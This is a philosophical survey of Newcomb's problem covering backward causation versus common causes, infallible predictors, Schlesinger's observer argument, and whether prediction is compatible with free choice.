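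In *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice*, Ćirković and Cvetićanin doubt that the dwarfs could make their forecasts. Astronomers can predict the planets because the solar system is well isolated, but a person constantly interacts with beds, food and other people. In Newton's physics, forces act instantly at any distance, so an exact forecast would need data from the whole universe. If nothing travels faster than light, the dwarfs need data only from within 24 light-hours, but data from the edge of that region would arrive with no time left for calculation.

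Schmidt says that accurate local measurements are enough in Newtonian mechanics under reasonable conditions, though he admits he hasn't fully worked out a species of dwarfs that meets all his requirements. The objection is stronger against an infallible predictor than against a reliable one, because a distant star might shift the particles in someone's body without changing whether they take the £1,000.

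### Common cause or backward causation?

To defend backward causation, Schmidt must answer the objection that an earlier state produces both the choice and the cheque. He replies that in a deterministic world any two events have a common cause, so if a common cause ruled out causation between them, no event would cause another.

That reasoning is too quick. An earlier state of the world leads to the flame by way of the striking of the match, but it leads to the tiny cheque by way of the dwarfs' measurements, not the player's choice. If something from outside this deterministic world jolted the player's hand at the last second, the amount on the cheque would stay the same, whereas holding the match still would prevent the flame.

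The dwarfs' advice fits this reading. They give it before they make their prediction and say that afterwards it would be too late. Advice given before the prediction can change the player's state, which then affects both the choice and the cheque, without any influence on the past.

The murder trial is no better as evidence, because a court could punish the player for being willing to let a dwarf die. Ćirković and Cvetićanin try to turn the trial against Schmidt by having a dwarf engineer predict the jury's verdict and seal it in an envelope, but this adds nothing to the determinism that Schmidt's prosecutor had already accepted. They argue that if the jury convicts, the matching envelope shows that the jurors were as determined as the player, so they should have acquitted. But if the jury had acquitted, the envelope would have matched that verdict too.

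Leslie (1991) suggests a middle position. In a universe with two matching halves, a person who throws a stone ensures that their double throws one too, although no influence passes between them. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. Two-boxers will say that the thrower only learns what the double was going to do anyway.

On the common-cause reading, Schmidt's story is Mackie's case of the infallible psychologist, with physics in place of psychology. This makes it a better counterexample to Mackie than Schmidt's own reading does. If the choice really affected the cheque, the story would be a case of backward causation, where Mackie already recommends taking one box. If an earlier state produces both the choice and the cheque, and does so through the player's reasoning, compatibilists can say that the choice is open, the success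 is no accident and the choice has no effect on the cheque, a combination Mackie thought impossible.

Causal decision theorists normally take both boxes when the prediction and the choice have a common cause, but Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, argues that they should take only one. His model of the decision includes how the player's beliefs, desires and intentions cause the act. His argument resembles Mackie's advice to become a one-boxer before the predictor looks. It is harder to apply to a player who first hears of the game after the box has been filled, since nothing they then come to believe or intend can change what the predictor read.

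## Infallible predictors and free choice

### When the chance of error is zero

Nozick's predictor is almost certain to be right. If the player is completely certain that the prediction is right, two outcomes in the payoff table have probability zero: taking both boxes and finding the million, and taking one box and finding nothing. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Levi pointed out in 1975 that the player now seems to be choosing between two sure sums, which hardly requires a theory of choice.

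Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, developed the point by asking what price you would pay for a friend's winnings. You would pay up to $1,000,000 if you knew the friend would take one box, but only up to $1,000 if you knew the friend would take both. It seems strange to urge the friend to take both boxes when that choice lowers the price you would pay.

A two-boxer can agree to both prices, because they depend on what you can infer about the box from the friend's choice, not on whether the choice affects the box. A life insurer who believed the genetic theory in Nozick's example could reasonably charge the would-be academic less if he chose baseball, although baseball would not protect him from the disease.

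Seidenfeld also doubted that the principles of choice should change when the predictor's chance of error falls from tiny to zero. If the predictor errs once in a million predictions, one-boxing is worth $999,999 on average and two-boxing $1,001. If it never errs, the averages are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Each average changes by only one dollar, which is a weak reason to switch from two boxes to one.

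Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Ahmed's *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) are both about infallible predictors. Ahmed takes "infallible" to mean certain to be correct in fact. He argues that it is irrational to treat such a predictor as special, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. People choosing between gambles tend to care more about raising a chance from 99% to 100% than from 50% to 51%.

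If Ahmed is right, players should make the same choice whether the predictor is certain or nearly certain to be correct, but which choice remains open. One-boxers can start from the certain case, where their answer looks obvious, and extend it to the nearly certain one. David Lewis, as Craig reports, would take both boxes even if the predictor were infallible, knowing that he would get only $1,000. His answer to why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart was that the riches in this game are reserved for the irrational.

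### What the player has the power to do

Horgan put the dispute in terms of power. thiagovscoelho quotes two of Horgan's arguments, both about a predictor that is certain to be right.

The argument for taking both boxes is the dominance argument stated in terms of power. The contents of the closed box determine which two outcomes the player has the power to bring about, and in either case taking both boxes brings about the better one.

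The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. Even without evidence about which choice they will make, the player knows that they will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. Horgan infers that the player lacks the power to prove the predictor wrong. The player can still take either both boxes or one, so they have the power to get $1,000 with both or $1,000,000 with one, but not to bring about the other two outcomes.

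It is doubtful that players who know the predictor won't be wrong therefore lack the power to make it wrong. Someone can be certain that they won't give their savings to a stranger today and still be able to do it. Craig uses this distinction between what someone won't do and what they can't do to defend free will, although he takes only one box. A two-boxer can use it to argue that the player could take both boxes and get $1,001,000, but won't.

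A two-boxer also needs a reason to hold the contents fixed when comparing the options. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment offers one possible rule, which is to judge an option by how likely it is to turn out well in possible worlds where everything the decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. In Newcomb's problem, this means the opaque box has its actual contents, either the million or nothing, when judging both options.

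Horgan also imagined a version in which two-boxing leads to the player's death. Craig counts this as a practical reason to hold the predictor's accuracy fixed. The threat of death makes two-boxing much harder to recommend, but a two-boxer will say that the danger, like the presence of the million, was settled before the choice. Horgan came to regard the problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that are each part of being rational.

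So far "infallible" has meant that the predictor will not err. If it *cannot* err, the two-boxer's distinction no longer helps. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes would make the predictor wrong, which is impossible, so the player can't take both unless doing so would change what the predictor did. Likewise, if the box is empty, the player can't take only that box. Don Locke, another two-boxer, concluded that any choice except the predicted one is as impossible as changing the prediction.

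Craig avoids this conclusion by holding that God's earlier belief depends on the choice. He thinks our inability to falsify God's belief limits our freedom no more than our inability to both perform an act and not perform it. Two-boxers need not accept that account, but an infallible predictor poses little threat to their position. Either the player has only one option and advice is pointless, as Mackie held about infallible psychology, or the opaque box's contents depend on the choice and the dominance argument no longer applies.

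### Schlesinger's observer

Nozick's 1969 essay includes a third person who can see into the closed box through a transparent side and hopes that the player will take both. The philosopher George Schlesinger built an argument for two-boxing on such an observer in 1974. In Craig's retelling it runs roughly as follows:

1. The observer sees what is in the closed box and wants the best for the player.
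2. Whether the box is full or empty, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone, so the observer would advise taking both.
3. A sufficiently well-informed well-wisher advises what is in the player's best interests.
4. Taking both boxes is therefore in the player's best interests.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps and still recommends taking one box is claiming that the same choice both is and is not in the player's best interests.

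The physicist Mohan Kalelkar wrote to Scientific American to question whether the box must be either full or empty before anyone opens it. He suggested it might be like an electron in the two-slit experiment, which has not definitely gone through one slit or the other. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that someone might have been staring into the box from the far side for a week. Adding such an observer would answer Kalelkar's objection and doesn't seem to change the player's decision.

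Craig objects that the observer has overlooked what the box's contents reveal about the player's choice. A well-wisher who saw the million would be glad that the player was going to take one box, and one who saw an empty box would be sorry that the player was about to take both. Neither would have anything left to hope for. This objection works only if the predictor is certain to be right. If it is right nine times in ten, the observer can still hope that it is wrong this time.

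Craig also considers a player who sees the boxes' contents before choosing. He says that if this player saw the million and then took both boxes, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination or in some way unreal, a claim few one-boxers would want to rely on.

Schmidt replies to Schlesinger that the delay in his own story of the dwarfs prevents any adviser who knows the amount on the tiny cheque from speaking in time. But Schlesinger's argument doesn't need anyone to speak, because the advice is the same whichever amount is on the cheque, so the player can work it out alone. The dwarfs concede that a player who knew the amount would "of course" take everything.

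One-boxers do better to reject the third step. An observer who has seen the money learns nothing more about the box from the player's choice, but the player hasn't seen it, so for them the choice is still evidence. This position is consistent, but it means ignoring advice that a better-informed friend would give whatever the box held.

The observer's advice may also be defensible without the dominance principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal version of that principle because they think it has counterexamples. They instead defend two-boxing by linking rational choice to the option with the greatest actual value. Schlesinger's observer can see which option that is, and the player also knows which it is, but not how much it is worth.

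Schlesinger also concluded that nobody could predict such choices. According to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, he favored taking both boxes in 1974 because voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, argues for this by reductio, the method of rejecting an assumption because it leads to a contradiction. He says Newcomb's story leads to a contradiction, so some part of it must be impossible. Placing two boxes in front of a player is clearly possible. The part most likely to be impossible is the predictor's virtual infallibility, because nobody observes it directly. People infer it from the predictor's record, and Schlesinger holds that no evidence could ever establish it.

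The contradiction arises only if the arguments for one box and for two are both sound. Someone convinced by the argument about the observer already has a reason to reject the argument for one box, so they can keep the predictor in the thought experiment, as Lewis does.

The arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing conflict even if the predictor is right barely more than half the time, so showing that it isn't virtually infallible hardly changes the problem. Schlesinger would also have to show that nobody could predict choices noticeably better than chance, but people regularly do so with their friends.

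### Does prediction rule out freedom?

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov told Gardner's readers that he was a determinist but would take both boxes as a vote for free will. He expected the closed box to be empty, but if it held the million dollars, he would also have shown that God was not omniscient. Nozick remarked that nobody had made the parallel argument for taking only the closed box, which gets the player either a million dollars or proof that the being is fallible.

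In a passage that Craig quotes, Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit held that a predictor of this kind would show that free choice is an illusion, but that players would still have to act as if they had it. They recommended taking one box.

Both responses treat successful prediction as a sign that something else already fixes the choice. Nozick argued that a decision could be predictable even if nothing caused it. The decision could cause the earlier prediction, or the predictor could look ahead in time and see it. These are not ordinary ways to predict anything, but they are enough to show that predictability doesn't logically imply determinism, the view that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together fix every later event.

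Determinism doesn't imply predictability. The laws of nature might fix every event without being recursive, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could calculate the results. In such a world, nobody could forecast every choice by calculation, even though earlier conditions settled all of them.

This leaves the question of whether determinism itself would take away freedom. Nozick noted that calling free acts "uncaused" is not enough, because a person would hardly be responsible for something that just happened. He compared actions with beliefs. C. S. Lewis had argued that determinists cannot rationally believe in determinism, since on their own view their belief was caused. Nozick answered that the causes might "go through" reasons, so that a person comes to believe something only when the reasons for it are good. Similarly, the fact that one act is better than another might cause someone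 to do it.

Compatibilists can say the same of a player when the predictor foresees the player's choice by knowing which arguments will persuade them. Nozick admitted that this view is more comforting when people act well. It is harder to apply to wrong acts, where questions of responsibility matter most.

*The philosopher's paradox* links prediction and choice in a similar way, comparing a decision to a golf swing that needs a follow-through after the ball has been hit. A rational player's choice fits their earlier states of mind, which also lead to the prediction. The paper concludes that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. A two-boxer can accept this account and reply that changing the choice would not change a prediction already made, just as stopping the follow-through does not affect a ball already in the air.

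Dennis Ahern, whose argument Craig discusses, thought that divine foreknowledge implies either that people have control over what God believed in the past or that an otherwise free act stops being free simply because someone foresaw it. He found both implausible. If the predictor can err but won't, there is a third answer, which is that the player could have chosen otherwise and the prediction would then have been wrong. That answer isn't available if the predictor cannot err, so Ahern's dilemma is serious for God but not for Nozick's graduate student. James Cargile, whom Craig also quotes, thought that in both cases the player chooses freely and just can't avoid being "seen" doing it.

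### Predictions the player never sees

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács tries to show that complete prediction is impossible even in a deterministic world. The main example is a machine with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power. At 11:59 it must press a button to announce whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. A simple sensor detects which button the machine has pressed and lights the other bulb. The machine's announcement is therefore always false, even though it knows how the sensor works.

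This example depends on the sensor receiving the prediction. *Free Will* (Broadview Press, 2011) makes the same point with Fred, a contrary man who would change his socks to falsify any forecast he heard. A predictor who keeps the forecast secret, or writes it in a book Fred can't read, doesn't face this problem.

Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast secret until the player has chosen, after which the player can infer it from the contents of the closed box. The argument would apply if the closed box were transparent. A contrary player could then take both boxes on seeing the million and only the transparent, empty box on seeing nothing, so no prediction about that player could come true.

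Takács thinks the problem with revealing a prediction arises from a more basic obstacle, self-prediction. Suppose Peter uses a computer to monitor his own brain and calculate what he will decide. Reading the answer changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes it. If the computer corrects for this change, reading the new answer changes his brain again. But Takács accepts that a predictor may be right about another, completely independent agent. Newcomb's predictor is in that position as long as its forecast doesn't affect the player before the choice.

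A more ambitious argument, which Takács takes from Victor Gijsbers, does not need the announcement. It relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If an agent can run the predictor's method and then do the opposite of what it predicts, the method fails for that agent. This shows that no method works for every possible agent, but it does not show that none works for an ordinary person facing Newcomb's problem.

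Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a suitably contrary person would falsify even the best possible prediction. Lewis and Richardson dispute his proof in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. A contrary person who has to work out the prediction instead of hearing it must finish copying the predictor's calculation, while the predictor must finish a calculation that covers all this copying. It isn't obvious that both could ever finish. The player in Newcomb's problem knows almost nothing about the predictor's method, so they couldn't start copying the calculation.

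Takács assumes that a free act is one that no predictor could calculate. Compatibilists reject this definition and hold that a correct secret forecast does not threaten freedom.

### Can a deliberating player predict the choice?

Levi also objects to predicting one's own choice, but his reason concerns deliberation rather than physics. He holds that people deciding what to do must treat every option as a serious possibility and should not assign probabilities to the options.

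In Levi's argument, a player who prefers one-boxing is offered a betting ticket that pays $100 if they one-box. The player can win by doing what they already prefer, so the ticket is worth buying at any price up to $100. If the highest acceptable price measures the player's probability of one-boxing, they must be certain that they will one-box. But then two-boxing is no longer a serious possibility, and so no longer an option. The same reasoning would apply to every decision, so principles of choice would have no inferior options to rule out. Levi avoids this result by refusing to assign probabilities to the player's options.

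Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that being ready to buy the ticket *and* one-box is different from being ready to buy the ticket considered on its own. A player with any doubt that they would one-box would be wary of paying the full $100, since they could at best break even.

Levi replies that the offer creates four options: one box or two, with or without the ticket. If the player controls all four, there is no room for doubt that they will carry out the one they choose. Any room for doubt would mean that the player is forecasting their behavior instead of deciding what to do, and Levi does not object to probabilities in that case.

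This is reasonable for a choice made on the spot, though less so for a resolution to do something next week. But the price of the ticket seems a poor measure of belief. An undecided player might think it 70% likely that they will one-box and still pay $99, because buying the ticket would settle their choice. Levi allows that people can have such beliefs without contradicting themselves, but he claims that the beliefs are no use in deliberation if they can't help to determine expected values.

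Levi thinks the thesis shows that Newcomb's problem raises no real dispute between decision theories. As he reads it, the story gives only the probability of each choice given the prediction. To work out the probability of the prediction given the choice, the player must also assign a probability to each prediction. Together, these probabilities imply a probability for the player's own choice, which Levi says the player may not assign.

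The objection fails if the story directly gives the probability of the prediction given each choice. The expected values then depend only on p and q, the chances of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing, not on the probability of the player's own choice. Levi himself accepts theories that evaluate options this way. The dominance argument uses no probabilities, so it still conflicts with the expected-value argument.

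His thesis causes more trouble for causal decision theorists who want to calculate an expected value, because they need an overall probability that the box is full. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, for example, a 50% chance that the box is full implies a 50% chance that the player will one-box. In Newcomb's problem they can choose without knowing the overall probability that the box is full, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever that probability is.
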